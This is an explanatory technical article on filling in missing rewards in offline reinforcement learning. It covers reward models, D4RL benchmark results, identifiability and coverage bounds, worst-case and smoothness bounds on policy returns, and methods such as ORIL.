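# Filling in missing rewards in offline reinforcement learning, and what the filled-in rewards can and cannot show

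## Fixed datasets, missing rewards and how they are filled

Offline reinforcement learning trains a decision-making program from a fixed record of past behaviour. Because the program doesn't try out actions while it learns, the approach is attractive where trial and error is slow or dangerous, as with robots and hospital patients. The training methods need a reward, or score, for every recorded step, but many records have scores for only a few. A common remedy is to train a second model on the scored steps and use it to estimate the missing scores. The program then learns from these estimates, and researchers sometimes use them to evaluate the program too.

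### States, rewards and returns

Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, a tutorial on the field, build the problem from a few parts. A state describes the situation at one moment; for a walking robot it might hold the angle and speed of every joint. An action is whatever the robot does next. The environment then moves to a new state, and a reward, a single number, grades the step. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. The aim is a policy with a high return, meaning its expected total reward, with later rewards shrunk by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1:

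J(π) = E[ r(s₀, a₀) + γ r(s₁, a₁) + γ² r(s₂, a₂) + … ]

Here π is the policy, s and a are the states it visits and the actions it takes, and E is the average over random outcomes. With γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts about 37% as much as the same reward now.

The same quantity has a second form, which turns out to be the more useful one when rewards are missing. The occupancy of a policy is how often it visits each state and action, with later visits discounted. Zhang, Chaudhari and da Silva (2026), in *Uncertainty-Guided Reward Labeling for Reinforcement Learning under Limited Feedback*, define it as

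d(s, a) = (1 − γ) Σₜ γᵗ Pr(sₜ = s, aₜ = a)

where the factor 1 − γ makes the occupancies add up to 1. The return is then the average reward under d, divided by 1 − γ. This keeps apart where the policy goes (the occupancy) and what each place is worth (the reward). A dataset can hold plenty of information about the first and very little about the second.

In ordinary reinforcement learning, a program alternates between acting and learning. In offline reinforcement learning, it learns from a fixed set of transitions, each of which records a state, an action, the next state and sometimes a reward. The behaviour policy is whatever produced the data, such as a doctor, a script, a half-trained program or a mixture of these, and its exact rule need not be known. A transition is labelled if its reward was recorded and unlabelled if it was not. The true reward is the one that defines the task, whether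 or not it was recorded.

### Why rewards go missing

Recording behaviour has become easy in many fields, but judging it is still hard. Zhang and colleagues give the example of drug discovery, where a generative model can propose many candidate molecules but checking them takes expensive simulations or laboratory experiments. The need for human judgment similarly limits how many of a language model's answers can be graded.

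Sometimes rewards are missing because the data come from another task. At DeepMind, Cabi, Gómez Colmenarejo and colleagues (2019), in *Scaling data-driven robotics with reward sketching and batch reinforcement learning*, stored over 400 hours of recordings of everything their robot arms did, whatever the purpose or quality. A recording of an arm lifting a green block contains no reward for inserting a USB key. So for each new task, people watched a subset of the episodes and drew a curve from 0 to 1 under each video to show the robot's progress. One annotator could label hundreds of frames a minute. The team used these labels to train a reward model, a function that predicts the rewards of other transitions, and applied it to all the stored data. The annotators mostly agreed on which of two moments in an episode was better but used the scale inconsistently, so the team trained the model to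 rank moments within an episode instead of fitting the drawn values directly.

Cabi and colleagues needed a new reward model for each task. More recent work in robotics aims for one model that works across many tasks and robots, but it lacks complete data on failures. *Robometer* (2026) uses more than a million trajectories from 21 types of robot, but some of the failed attempts have no progress score. *RoboReward* (2026) starts from demonstrations that are mostly successes and has to create examples of failure from them.

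In medicine the reward is usually a health outcome, which may be recorded only in a doctor's notes. Sonabend-W, Laha and colleagues (2020), in *Semi-Supervised Off Policy Reinforcement Learning*, wanted to learn which sequence of treatments suits which patient with inflammatory bowel disease. Hospital records listed the treatments, but someone had to read the chart to find out whether a patient had responded, and this information was available for only a small share of patients. Diagnostic codes and key terms in the notes are related to the outcome but not accurate enough to replace it. The team therefore used them, together with the patient's history and treatment, to predict the missing outcomes, and learned treatment rules from the completed data. They also refitted the predictions so that errors in the first model would not carry over into the rules. The codes and terms are used only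 to fill in outcomes, because they arise after the treatment and so a treatment rule cannot depend on them.

Those outcomes could be recovered with effort, but others are never recorded. *Off-Policy Evaluation for Missingness-Aware Policies in MDPs* (Wei, Qu and Miao, 2026) describes patients with chronic disease who skip a quality-of-life questionnaire while the hospital keeps recording their laboratory results. Patients who are getting worse may be more likely to skip it, in which case the available answers come from an unrepresentative group.

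### Filling in and relabelling

Reward imputation means filling in missing rewards with estimates. Relabelling is broader because it assigns new rewards to recorded transitions and may overwrite existing ones. The two overlap in the DeepMind work, where old recordings made for one purpose later received estimated rewards for another.

Hindsight relabelling changes the goal of a recorded attempt to match what the robot did. *Learning from Hindsight for VLA Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a robot that is told to put a green container in a bowl but puts a roll of tape there instead. The attempt gets no reward under the original instruction, but the same recording becomes a success if the instruction is changed to "put the tape in the bowl". The paper traces the idea to hindsight experience replay, an earlier method that replaces a missed goal with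 the outcome the robot reached. If that outcome is a position that sensors can read, the new label requires no guessing and is correct by construction.

With instructions in ordinary language, somebody or something has to work out what the robot accomplished. Xu and colleagues give that job to a vision-language model, which may grade an unclear attempt 0.5 instead of 0 or 1. At that point relabelling depends on estimates just as imputation does. (Their robot goes on acting while it learns, so the method is not offline. On a physical arm it raised success from 0% to 56% within 160 attempts, against 22% for the same training without hindsight.)

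### From a few labels to a policy

The usual procedure has four steps: fit a reward model on the labelled transitions, use it to label the rest, run an offline algorithm on the completed dataset, and evaluate the resulting policy. Romeo and Bagdanov (2024) use about the plainest version in *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Imputed Rewards*. They kept the rewards for 1% of the transitions in some standard datasets and hid the others. They then trained a small two-layer neural network to predict reward from state and action, minimising the squared error on the 1%. They used its predictions as rewards for the other 99% and left the recorded rewards unchanged.

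From here on the learning algorithm has no way to tell a recorded reward from a guess. Most offline algorithms estimate action values, written Q(s, a): the return to expect from taking action a in state s and following the policy afterwards. These values obey a recursion,

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ E[ Q(s′, a′) ]

where s′ and a′ are the next state and action. The label takes the place of r. If a label is too high by some amount, the value of that step is too high by the same amount, and the steps that lead to it inherit a discounted share. A reward model can therefore be wrong in one spot and change decisions made well before it.

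The third step is difficult even when no rewards are missing. A policy that improves on the data must act differently from it, and the estimates for those actions have little data behind them. Levine and colleagues use a policy that only imitates perfect examples to illustrate how fast errors can accumulate. Suppose it errs with probability ε in familiar states. One mistake can take it into unfamiliar states, where ε no longer applies, so the bound on its total mistakes over H steps grows with H²ε. If the policy could visit its own states and receive correct answers there, the bound would grow with Hε. For 100 steps and an error rate of one in a thousand, ignoring constants, the bounds are 10 mistakes and 0.1 mistakes respectively. Algorithms that choose actions by estimated value also favour whichever actions they overestimate.

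Offline algorithms respond by keeping the policy near the data, and four of them recur in work on missing rewards.

TD3+BC does this most directly. It builds on TD3, in which one network estimates action values and another picks actions, and adds a penalty for picking an action unlike the recorded one. "BC" stands for behavioural cloning, which is plain imitation.

Conservative Q-learning (CQL) adjusts the value estimates as it fits them. It lowers the estimates for actions that the policy might favour and raises those for recorded actions, so an action that never appears in the data is at a disadvantage.

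During training, implicit Q-learning (IQL) estimates action values only for recorded actions. It estimates how well the better recorded actions do in each state, then trains the policy to imitate the data, giving those actions more weight.

Pessimistic value iteration computes values from later steps to earlier ones and subtracts a penalty from each estimate, which is larger where the dataset has few similar transitions. The method's appeal is mainly theoretical. Zhang and colleagues use an algorithm of this type because it guarantees a bound on how far the learned policy falls short of the best one, and this bound depends on the recorded transitions, not on which of them have reward labels. However, the bound measures the shortfall using the rewards the algorithm received, which may be guesses.

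The other three have the same limitation in their standard forms. They guard against actions absent from the dataset, but staying near the data does not help when the reward model overestimates the reward for a recorded transition.

### D4RL and its scores

Most of the experiments evaluate methods on *D4RL* (Fu, Nachum and colleagues, 2020), a collection of simulated tasks, each released with a dataset and a simulator. *Minari* (Younis, Perez-Vicente and colleagues, 2026) still calls it the default benchmark for the field.

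The dataset names indicate how good the behaviour policy was. For the three simulated walkers and runners (HalfCheetah, Hopper and Walker2d), Fu and colleagues made the "medium" data by stopping a policy's training early and recording a million steps of its behaviour. "Medium-replay" contains everything the policy experienced in training up to that level. "Medium-expert" mixes medium and expert behaviour in equal parts. In Maze2D, the data come from a planner that steers a ball to one random goal after another. The learned policy must reach a fixed goal, which it can do by joining pieces of different journeys. AntMaze replaces the ball with a four-legged robot and gives a reward only when the robot reaches the goal.

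Returns on such different tasks have no common scale, so D4RL normalises them:

score = 100 × (policy's return − random policy's return) / (expert's return − random policy's return)

Scores are linear in return, with 0 matching random actions and 100 matching the expert, and they can exceed 100. The expert is a trained program for the locomotion tasks and a hand-designed controller for Maze2D, while for AntMaze 100 is an estimate of the highest possible score. Scores from different dataset collections aren't directly comparable. Younis and colleagues rebuilt the D4RL tasks on current software and also published new locomotion datasets, whose experts earn 1.34 times the return of D4RL's experts on HalfCheetah and 1.49 times on Walker2d, so a score of 100 is harder to reach on the new datasets.

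On this scale, Romeo and Bagdanov's experiment came out as follows, averaged over nine locomotion datasets.

| Algorithm | All true rewards | Labelled 1% only | 1% plus imputed rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| TD3+BC | 75.27 | 9.19 | 68.51 |
| IQL | 76.96 | 11.51 | 48.82 |

Imputation recovered most of the lost performance for TD3+BC and much less for IQL, although both learned from rewards filled in by the same method. On the medium-expert data for Hopper, a one-legged robot, IQL gained almost nothing (21.84 to 22.94), while TD3+BC rose from 11.62 to 83.65. The final score therefore depends on the algorithm as well as the labels. The comparison with the 1% runs also favors the reward model. Those runs had a hundredth of the transitions, so imputation added a great deal of information about how the robots move as well as the rewards, and the two effects cannot be separated using the table.

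These scores are at least true returns, because the simulator computes the real reward at every step of the test. It can do so only because the rewards in D4RL were never really missing; the experimenters hid them. A hospital has no such simulator. It can try to estimate from old records how a new policy would do, which researchers call off-policy evaluation, but in 2020 Fu and colleagues thought such estimates too unreliable to build a benchmark on, and with most outcomes missing they have even less to go on. What is always at hand is the imputed return, the total counted with the reward model's own labels. The occupancy formula shows how it relates to the true one:

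imputed return = true return + (average label error under the policy's occupancy) / (1 − γ)

Training pushes up the left-hand side, and the increase can come from either term on the right. Cabi and colleagues saw it come from the second term on real robots. In early rounds, before the labels covered enough situations, their policies often found behaviour that the reward model scored highly but nobody wanted. An annotator had to watch the robot, draw new curves for those episodes and start the cycle again, typically two or three times per task. They could catch the error because they could run the robot and watch it. Where nobody can do that, the only evidence is the rising return on filled-in rewards, which doesn't show which term has increased.

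## What the labelled data leave undetermined

A quantity is identified if only one value of it is consistent with the distribution of the observed data and the stated assumptions. For example, a hospital may want to know whether a new treatment policy is better than its old one. If two possible true rewards would produce the same distribution of records but rank the policies in opposite orders, the ranking is not identified, and the hospital could not determine it even with unlimited records of the kind it already has.

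### The return gap

Let r be the true reward, r̂ the training label (the recorded reward where there is one and the reward model's prediction elsewhere) and d_π the occupancy of a policy π. The gap between true and imputed return is the average of r − r̂ under d_π, divided by 1 − γ. This equality is exact because changing the labels does not change where π goes in the environment. *The Provable Benefits of Unsupervised Data Sharing for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Hu, Yang and colleagues, 2023) uses the same relation to turn a limit on label errors into a limit on errors in return. Dividing by 1 − γ magnifies small errors. With γ = 0.99, an average error of 0.01 per step changes the return by 1, which is the maximum reward for a single step when rewards range from 0 to 1.

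Usually the question is whether a new policy π′ improves on an old one π. Applying the identity to both policies gives

true change − imputed change = Σ [ d_π′(s, a) − d_π(s, a) ] · [ r(s, a) − r̂(s, a) ] / (1 − γ)

where the sum runs over all states and actions. A label error now matters only where the two policies differ in how often they go. If the reward model is 0.2 too high everywhere, the errors cancel, because both occupancies add up to 1. (They don't cancel when episodes can end early and the error stops with them. A walking robot that stays upright longer then collects the extra 0.2 more often.) The harmful errors are overestimates in places that the new policy visits more than the old one did, and training on r̂ steers the policy towards exactly those places.

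### Three regions

With unlimited data of the same kind, every pair of state and action falls into one of three regions.

| Region | Where the action leads | What it pays |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled | determined | determined |
| Recorded without labels | determined | open |
| Absent from the dataset | open | open |

The top row assumes that the chance of recording a reward does not depend on how high the reward is. In a finite dataset with continuous states, hardly any state occurs twice, so the boundaries between the rows are not sharp, and what the labels determine depends on how far they can be generalised to nearby states.

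An action missing from the dataset can leave much more of a policy's return undetermined than a recorded transition with no reward label. With rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99, the highest possible return is 100. If a policy makes one recorded but unlabelled transition at step 10, and all its other transitions are labelled, about 0.9 points of its return are undetermined. If it instead takes an action at step 10 that isn't in the dataset, the states that follow are unknown too, and about 90 points are undetermined.

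Li, Misra and colleagues (2023) proved in *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* that, under some technical conditions, many pessimistic offline algorithms do nearly as well as possible for every reward in a set that matches the dataset's labels on the data and differs elsewhere. These algorithms therefore learn policies that stay among the recorded transitions, where the labels may still be guesses.

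### A gain that could be a loss

In a simple case, an agent makes a single decision with three possible actions and rewards between 0 and 1. The dataset has many labelled examples of action A, which gives a reward of 0.5, and action B, which gives 0.6. It also has many unlabelled examples of action C. There is only one step, so γ is 0 and the return is the average reward.

The old policy chooses A and B equally often and receives an average reward of 0.55. The reward model predicts a reward of 0.9 for C. After training on that label, the new policy chooses B 60% of the time and C 40%.

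imputed return = 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.72

true return = 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × r(C), which is between 0.36 and 0.76

The apparent gain is 0.17, but the true change could be anything from −0.19 to +0.21, so even its sign is undetermined. The new policy is better than the old one only if r(C) is above 0.475. Every label in the dataset is consistent with both r(C) = 0.8, where the new policy earns 0.68 and beats the old one, and r(C) = 0.2, where it earns 0.44 and does worse.

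Giving up A lowers expected reward by 0.25 and choosing B more often raises it by 0.06, so the new policy is 0.19 worse on the labelled actions. All of the apparent gain comes from the guess about C. The usual check on a reward model, testing it on held-out labels, would not catch a bad guess, because the model can predict the labels for A and B perfectly and still be wrong about C.

More training makes matters worse, because the best policy under the filled-in rewards is to choose C every time. That policy has an imputed return of 0.9, but its true return could be anywhere between 0 and 1. Choosing B every time has a return of 0.6, whatever the reward for C. The labels therefore support an improvement of 0.05, but training on r̂ leads to the policy of always choosing C instead.

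If the same choice recurs forever with γ = 0.99, every figure is 100 times as large. The imputed return is 72, the true return is between 36 and 76, and the old policy's return is 55.

### Where the algorithm asks for a reward

Suppose there is also an action D that was never recorded. Whether the reward model's prediction for D matters depends on the algorithm. Hu and colleagues predict a reward for each unlabelled transition, merge these transitions with the labelled ones and run IQL on the result. This procedure never uses a predicted reward for D. TD3+BC and CQL need values for unrecorded actions, but these come from the value network, and the reward model is still used only on recorded transitions.

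Model-based algorithms such as MOPO learn to predict the next state as well as the reward, then train the policy partly on simulated experience. A simulated step can land in the absent region, in a state unlike any in the recordings, and the reward model has to extrapolate there too. The penalties these algorithms put on unfamiliar steps therefore have to cover errors in the reward as well as in the dynamics. The return gap also gains a term, because the policy's occupancy may differ between the simulation and the world.

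### Measuring coverage

The three regions sort states and actions into kinds, but a policy that visits C once in a thousand decisions is in less trouble than one that visits it every time. Researchers therefore compare a policy's occupancy with the make-up of the dataset. Rashidinejad, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning*, define single-policy concentrability as the largest ratio between the two:

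C_π = max over (s, a) of d_π(s, a) / μ(s, a)

where μ(s, a) is the share of the dataset at that state and action. It equals 1 when the data come from π itself, and it is infinite when π goes somewhere the data never do. The older, stricter requirement was uniform concentrability, which takes the maximum over all policies and so demands data even on behaviour that no sensible policy would show.

Suppose the recordings in the example are 45% A, 45% B and 10% C. The new policy chooses C 40% of the time, so its concentrability is 0.4/0.1 = 4, which is reasonably low. The uniform version is 10, the value for a policy that always chooses C. But C never appears among the labelled transitions, so the new policy's concentrability over those is infinite. Each policy therefore has two concentrabilities in a partly labelled dataset, one over all the recordings and one over the labelled transitions, and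 a low value for the first does not show that the reward labels cover the policy's choices.

Li and colleagues describe finite concentrability for the best policy as a standard assumption, and in the worst case a necessary one, for learning to match that policy. Steier (2026), in *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning*, goes further, claiming that when the coefficient is infinite, consistent policy improvement is impossible without further assumptions. Read literally, this is too strong. If C's reward is 0.8, the best policy always chooses C and has infinite concentrability on the labels. The labels then cannot support convergence to the best policy, but switching to B still improves on the old policy.

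The coverage coefficient, which Hu and colleagues use, allows for resemblance between actions. It assumes a list of d features φ(s, a) for every state and action, and it is the largest number c for which

average of φφᵀ over the dataset ⪰ c × average of φφᵀ under the best policy

holds from every starting state. The symbol ⪰ means that the inequality holds in every direction of the feature space. Here a high number is good, and zero means that the best policy relies on some combination of features that never varies in the data. If every action has a feature of its own, the coefficient is simply 1 divided by the concentrability (for the new policy in the example, 0.25 on the recordings and 0 on the labels).

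The answer can change when actions share features. Suppose A, B and C are doses of 1, 2 and 3 units of a drug, and the reward is linear in the dose. The labels for A and B then determine the line, so the reward for C must be 0.7, and the new policy earns 0.64, which is a real improvement. The coverage coefficient of the labels is now positive, although C still has no label. The coefficient is only as reliable as the assumption that the reward is linear, which labels at two doses cannot test.

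### What more recordings can teach

Hu and colleagues assume this kind of linearity for both rewards and transitions. Their algorithm lowers each predicted reward according to its uncertainty before training the policy. They prove a bound on how far the result falls short of the best policy. Leaving out constants and logarithms, it is

shortfall ≤ [ r_max / (1 − γ)² ] √( d³ / (N₀C₀ + N₁C₁) ) + [ r_max / (1 − γ) ] √( d² / (N₀C₀) )

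where r_max is the highest possible reward, N₀ and N₁ are the numbers of labelled and unlabelled transitions, and C₀ and C₁ are their coverage coefficients. The part with N₁ in it concerns the dynamics. Any transition shows where an action led, labelled or not, so every recording counts. The other part concerns the reward, and only N₀ and C₀ appear there.

Adding a million unlabelled transitions to 10,000 labelled ones of the same quality shrinks the dynamics part by a factor of about ten and leaves the reward part unchanged. Hu and colleagues point out that in the limit of infinite unlabelled data, the learner knows exactly where every action leads and faces a linear bandit, a problem of choosing among options whose rewards depend on known features through unknown weights.

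Unlabelled recordings can improve the reward model's predictions in one way. A network trained on more video may get better at recognising a closed drawer, and so predict the reward more accurately when a drawer is closed. But this improvement depends on an assumption that links appearance to reward. If nothing connects C's appearance with a label, more video of C cannot reveal the reward for C.

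Zhang and colleagues sharpen the reward part. In their bound, it depends on the reward model's average squared uncertainty over the states and actions that the best policy visits, so large uncertainties weigh more. A label can therefore remove a lot of uncertainty and still be nearly useless if the best policy never goes near the labelled state and action. Finding the best policy requires knowing the reward, so one cannot know in advance which labels matter.

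### Bounds instead of guesses

Instead of guessing r(C), one can report the whole range of returns that the data allow. Khan, Saveski and Ugander (2023), in *Off-policy evaluation beyond overlap*, do this for one-step decisions such as which article to show a visitor. They split a policy's value into two parts. The data identify the part from actions that the old policy sometimes took in the same circumstances, but not the part from actions that it never took there. Setting the unknown outcomes to their lowest and highest possible values gives worst-case bounds, called Manski bounds after the economist Charles Manski. In the example, 0.36 and 0.76 are such bounds.

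In longer problems, as long as the policy stays on recorded ground, the same reasoning gives

width of the range = (share of occupancy without labels) × (highest − lowest reward) / (1 − γ)

When γ = 0.99, the return of a policy that spends 1% of its discounted time on unlabelled transitions is known to within one point out of 100. If the policy spends 40% of its discounted time on them, the range is 40 points wide, which is rarely useful.

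For a comparison it is better to bound the difference directly than to bound each policy and see whether the ranges overlap. If the old policy had also chosen C 40% of the time, the unknown reward would drop out of the difference altogether, though each policy's own range would still be 0.4 wide. With rewards between 0 and 1 and Δ(s, a) = d_π′(s, a) − d_π(s, a), the lowest possible change in true return is

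[ Σ over labelled (s, a) of Δ · r − Σ over unlabelled (s, a) of max(−Δ, 0) ] / (1 − γ)

and the highest replaces the subtracted sum with an added sum of max(Δ, 0). If the lowest value is above zero, the new policy is better whatever the missing rewards are.

Narrower bounds require an assumption. Khan and colleagues assume smoothness, meaning that the average outcome changes by at most L for each unit of distance between two cases. The outcome at an unlabelled case can then differ from the outcome at any labelled case by at most L times the distance between them. The bounds are the tightest lower and upper limits this gives across the labelled cases.

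Suppose A, B and C in the example lie on a line at 0, 0.5 and 1. (Khan and colleagues measure distance between people who might receive the same action, but the arithmetic is the same.) The labels for A and B differ by 0.1 over a distance of 0.5, so L is at least 0.2. If L is exactly 0.2, C's reward is between 0.5 and 0.7, and the new policy earns between 0.56 and 0.64, which is more than the old policy's 0.55. If L is 0.4, C's reward is between 0.4 and 0.8, and the new policy earns between 0.52 and 0.68, so it could be better or worse than the old one. The improvement is certain only if L is below 0.25. The reward model's prediction of 0.9 for C requires an L of at least 0.6, three times the slope between A and B, which is a reason to doubt the prediction even without any observed reward for C.

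Khan and colleagues recommend deciding what a policy must achieve, finding the largest L at which the bounds still guarantee it, and asking whether that L is believable. They tried this on an hour of visits to Yahoo's front page, where the site had picked the featured article at random. They removed some of the data, as if the site had never shown certain articles to visitors who seemed unlikely to click, and then evaluated policies that would show those articles to some of these visitors. Filling in the missing clicks with a fitted model overestimated how well the policies did, judged against the original random data. With L = 1, the smoothness bounds were 73.5% to 91.5% narrower than the worst-case ones, depending on the policy, even though L = 1 is a loose assumption that doesn't limit how much the probability of a click can differ between two visitors at opposite ends of one feature.

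Data can show that L is too small but never that it is large enough. In a second experiment, with a classification dataset about yeast, Khan and colleagues found that in large samples the fitted outcomes almost always changed faster than L = 1 or L = 2 allowed, so those values were too small. With L = 3 and 10,000 observations, the intervals contained the true value to within 0.01 in 96.9% of trials. But the outcome may change much faster outside the observed region than inside it, in which case the true L is larger than the data suggest. Khan and colleagues also warn that in spaces with many dimensions most points are far apart and the bounds become loose. This problem arises for a robot with dozens of joint angles and a camera, unless someone finds a measure of distance under which nearby situations have similar rewards.

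### Noise is a different problem

Sampling noise also produces wrong rewards, and it is easy to confuse with rewards the data leave undetermined because in both cases the learner ends up preferring an overrated action. Rashidinejad and colleagues describe a choice among several actions where the best one always gives a reward of 0.5 and each of the others gives 1 a quarter of the time and 0 otherwise. If the dataset contains one of the poor actions only once, with a reward of 1, its average is 1 and a naive learner picks it. More data fixes this. For a cautious learner that marks down rarely tried actions, the expected loss shrinks roughly as √(C*/N), where C* is the best policy's concentrability and N is the number of labelled examples, so four times the data halves the loss. When C* is infinite, the formula gives no guarantee at any N.

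Conversely, the data can determine an answer in principle when nobody could collect enough of them to estimate it. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (Jiang and Xie, 2025) discusses importance sampling, which estimates a new policy's return by giving more weight to recorded episodes that the new policy would have been likely to produce. This works in principle if the policy that collected the data sometimes took every action that the new one takes. But the weights multiply over the steps. If the old policy chose between two actions at random and the new one always takes the first, the number of episodes needed grows like 2 to the power of the episode length, or about 10¹⁵ for 50 steps. If there is only one state, this problem can be avoided by estimating each action's average reward and adding up the estimates over the steps, whereas no method can recover r(C) from labels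 on A and B alone.

### Rewards inferred from preferences and demonstrations

The labels discussed so far have been numbers. Often people instead say which of two attempts they prefer, or demonstrate the task, and an algorithm infers a reward that would explain what they did. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out what even unlimited evidence of this kind leaves undetermined. Many rewards always fit the evidence, but this is often harmless.

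The main reason is potential shaping. Pick any function Φ of the state and replace the reward r by

r(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Over an episode, the added terms cancel in pairs, leaving only −Φ at the starting state. If Φ is the same at every possible start, each episode's return shifts by the same constant, so preferences between episodes don't change. Skalse and colleagues prove that if people compare whole episodes and err more often when the two returns are close, their comparisons determine the reward up to this kind of shaping and the rewards of transitions that can never occur. Even knowing the exact return of every episode would not rule out shaping in which Φ is zero at the start. All these rewards rank policies the same way, so a learner can use any of them.

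They call an ambiguity masking when it lets the reward vary freely on some set of transitions. Masking transitions that can never occur is harmless. A gap in the labels also masks transitions, but a policy can reach these, so changing their rewards can reverse the ranking, as it did with C.

Comparisons without errors reveal less than noisy ones, because they show only the order of the returns, not the distances between them. Those distances can determine which policy is better. Suppose one policy always reaches an outcome worth 0.5, and another reaches outcomes worth 0.2 and 0.9 equally often, for a higher average of 0.55. If the first policy's outcome were worth 0.6 instead, the order of the three outcomes would be the same, but the first policy would be better. The DeepMind team trained its reward model on the ranking of moments within an episode, which carries some of this risk of misjudging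 policies, even for moments that annotators judged.

Demonstrations of the best policy give little information about states that the policy avoids. This does not prevent copying the policy in the same environment, but it can cause problems when the environment changes. Skalse and colleagues show that if the reward depends on the next state, a reward that fits perfectly in one environment can be arbitrarily wrong in another where the same action leads to different results.

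All these theorems assume that the evidence covers every possible episode or, for demonstrations, that the demonstrator's behaviour is known exactly. If the only comparisons are between episodes that use A and B, r(C) is as undetermined as it was with numerical labels, and the ambiguity of the comparisons adds to the uncertainty.

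## The view that a reward model should fill every gap

The most direct way to handle missing rewards is to predict all of them and then train as if the dataset were complete. Supporters of this approach argue that a reward is often much simpler than the behaviour that earns it, so a few labels may be enough to learn the reward.

### Why a few labels might be enough

In D4RL's simulated running tasks, for example, the reward is roughly forward speed minus a small penalty for effort, and Hopper and Walker2d add a bonus for every step on which the robot stays upright. Forward speed is one of the numbers in the state, so a model could learn this formula from relatively few examples if they are varied, whereas a policy for the same robot has to coordinate all the joints at every step.

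Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, examined this argument for language models. Developers often train a reward model on people's preferences between answers and then train the language model against it. It is puzzling that this helps, because they could train the language model on the preferences directly, and the reward model cannot contain more information about those preferences than the data did. Swamy and colleagues prove that under ideal conditions both methods lead to the same policy if the reward model and the policy can represent exactly the same reward functions. In practice, using a reward model usually works better. The explanation they find best supported is that good answers are easier to recognise than to write. A simple reward is then easier to learn from limited data, and training against it limits the search to policies that are optimal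 for some simple reward. This advantage disappears if the reward is as complicated as the policy. Filling in rewards has a second advantage in offline reinforcement learning, since it lets the algorithm use the information about the dynamics in unlabelled transitions.

An experiment in *RoboReward* suggests that better predictions do lead to better policies. It used several versions of a reward model, saved at different stages of training, and measured each one's error on held-out episodes of three simulated robot-arm tasks. Policies trained with the more accurate versions performed better. (These policies went on acting while they learned, so the setting was not offline.)

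### Scores and success labels

If the labels are numbers, the usual method is regression. The model f has adjustable weights θ, and training makes the squared error on the labelled transitions as small as possible:

loss(θ) = average over labelled data of [ f(s, a; θ) − r ]²

Using a reward model to fill every gap assumes that the reward depends on things the model receives as input, and that the labelled transitions resemble the unlabelled ones. Training with squared error also pulls predictions towards averages. If 1 in 50 transitions that look the same to the model has a reward of 1 and the rest have 0, the model will predict 0.02 for all 50. That average is correct, but it doesn't help the policy find the rewarded transition.

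Recommendation data show how badly regression can do when labels are sparse. Zhang, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *ROLeR*, worked with KuaiRec, a dataset from a short-video app in which the reward reflects how much of a video someone watches. Ordinary logs cover only a tiny share of the possible pairs of user and video. KuaiRec also contains a group of users whose response to almost every video is on record, so researchers can check predictions for pairs that the training logs lack. The standard reward model had large errors at every level of true reward. Zhang, Qiu and colleagues replaced its predictions with the average response of the k most similar users to the same video:

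r̂(user, video) = (1/k) × sum of the k neighbours' rewards for that video

This reduced the error at every level, and the policy's relative cumulative reward rose from 0.56 to 0.9. Some of the gain may not come from the better predictions, because the method also changed the penalty for uncertainty. Still, the study used real labels and tested beyond them, which is rare in this literature.

In many robot tasks the only score is success or failure. The reward model is then a classifier whose output R(s) lies between 0 and 1. With y = 1 for success and y = 0 for failure, its loss on each example is

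−y log R(s) − (1 − y) log(1 − R(s))

Someone still has to label the data used to train a reward model. *Semi-supervised reward learning for offline reinforcement learning* (2020) compares labels for every video frame with a single label for the whole episode. Episode labels take less work to provide, but a successful episode includes frames from before the success, and its label does not mark where the success begins. With enough episode labels, the paper's method still produced satisfactory policies without any frame labels.

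### Demonstrations against everything else

A robotics lab may have no failure labels at all, only some demonstrations and a large store of other recordings. Żołna, Novikov and colleagues (2020), in *Offline Learning from Demonstrations and Unlabeled Experience*, introduced a method called ORIL for this situation. It trains a classifier to tell the two sets apart and uses the output as the reward:

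loss = average over demonstrations of [ −log R(s) ] + average over unlabelled data of [ −log(1 − R(s)) ]

This loss counts successes in the unlabelled recordings as failures. Suppose a quarter of the unlabelled frames come from successful attempts at putting a peg in a hole. Frames with the peg in the hole make up 20% of the demonstrations, and therefore 5% of the unlabelled data. With unlimited data, the best R(s) is the frame's share of the demonstrations divided by the sum of its shares in both sets, so the peg frames get 0.2/0.25 = 0.8. A starting position that is equally common in both sets gets 0.5, even though the attempt hasn't begun.

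ORIL borrows a correction from positive-unlabelled learning, which deals with classification when only positive examples have labels. Let η be the proportion of successes in the unlabelled data. Since these data are a mixture of successes and failures, subtracting the successes' share of the loss leaves the part due to failures:

loss = η · E_demo[ −log R ] + E_unlabelled[ −log(1 − R) ] − η · E_demo[ −log(1 − R) ]

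With η = 0.25, the best value is now 1 for the peg frames and 0.25 for the starting position. Each value is the probability that such a frame in the unlabelled data comes from a success. Nobody knows η in practice, and Żołna and colleagues set it to 0.5.

Both versions of the loss rank the frames in the same order when data are unlimited. With a few hundred demonstrations, the greater danger is that a large network memorises them and gives 1 to every demonstration frame and 0 to everything else. To prevent this, Żołna and colleagues trained the reward model on altered copies of the images and on only half of the unlabelled recordings.

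Experiments with the method used four simulated tasks in which a robot arm moves objects. Each task had 8,000 episodes, and 161 to 298 of these served as demonstrations. The highest possible return was 400.

| Task | Imitating the demonstrations | 1 for demonstrations, 0 for the rest | Learned reward, uncorrected | Learned reward, corrected | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Box | 180 | 302 | 303 | 305 | 325 |
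| Insertion | 139 | 100 | 241 | 260 | 302 |
| Slide | 181 | 58 | 173 | 214 | 312 |
| Stack banana | 129 | 208 | 232 | 257 | 300 |

The third column uses fixed labels that depend only on which set an episode belongs to, so it needs no reward model. On Box, these labels did as well as the learned rewards, so the reward model added no measurable benefit there. On Insertion and Slide, they did worse than imitation and far worse than the learned rewards. The correction added between 2 and 41 points. Even so, the best learned reward on Slide scored only about two-thirds as high as the true reward.

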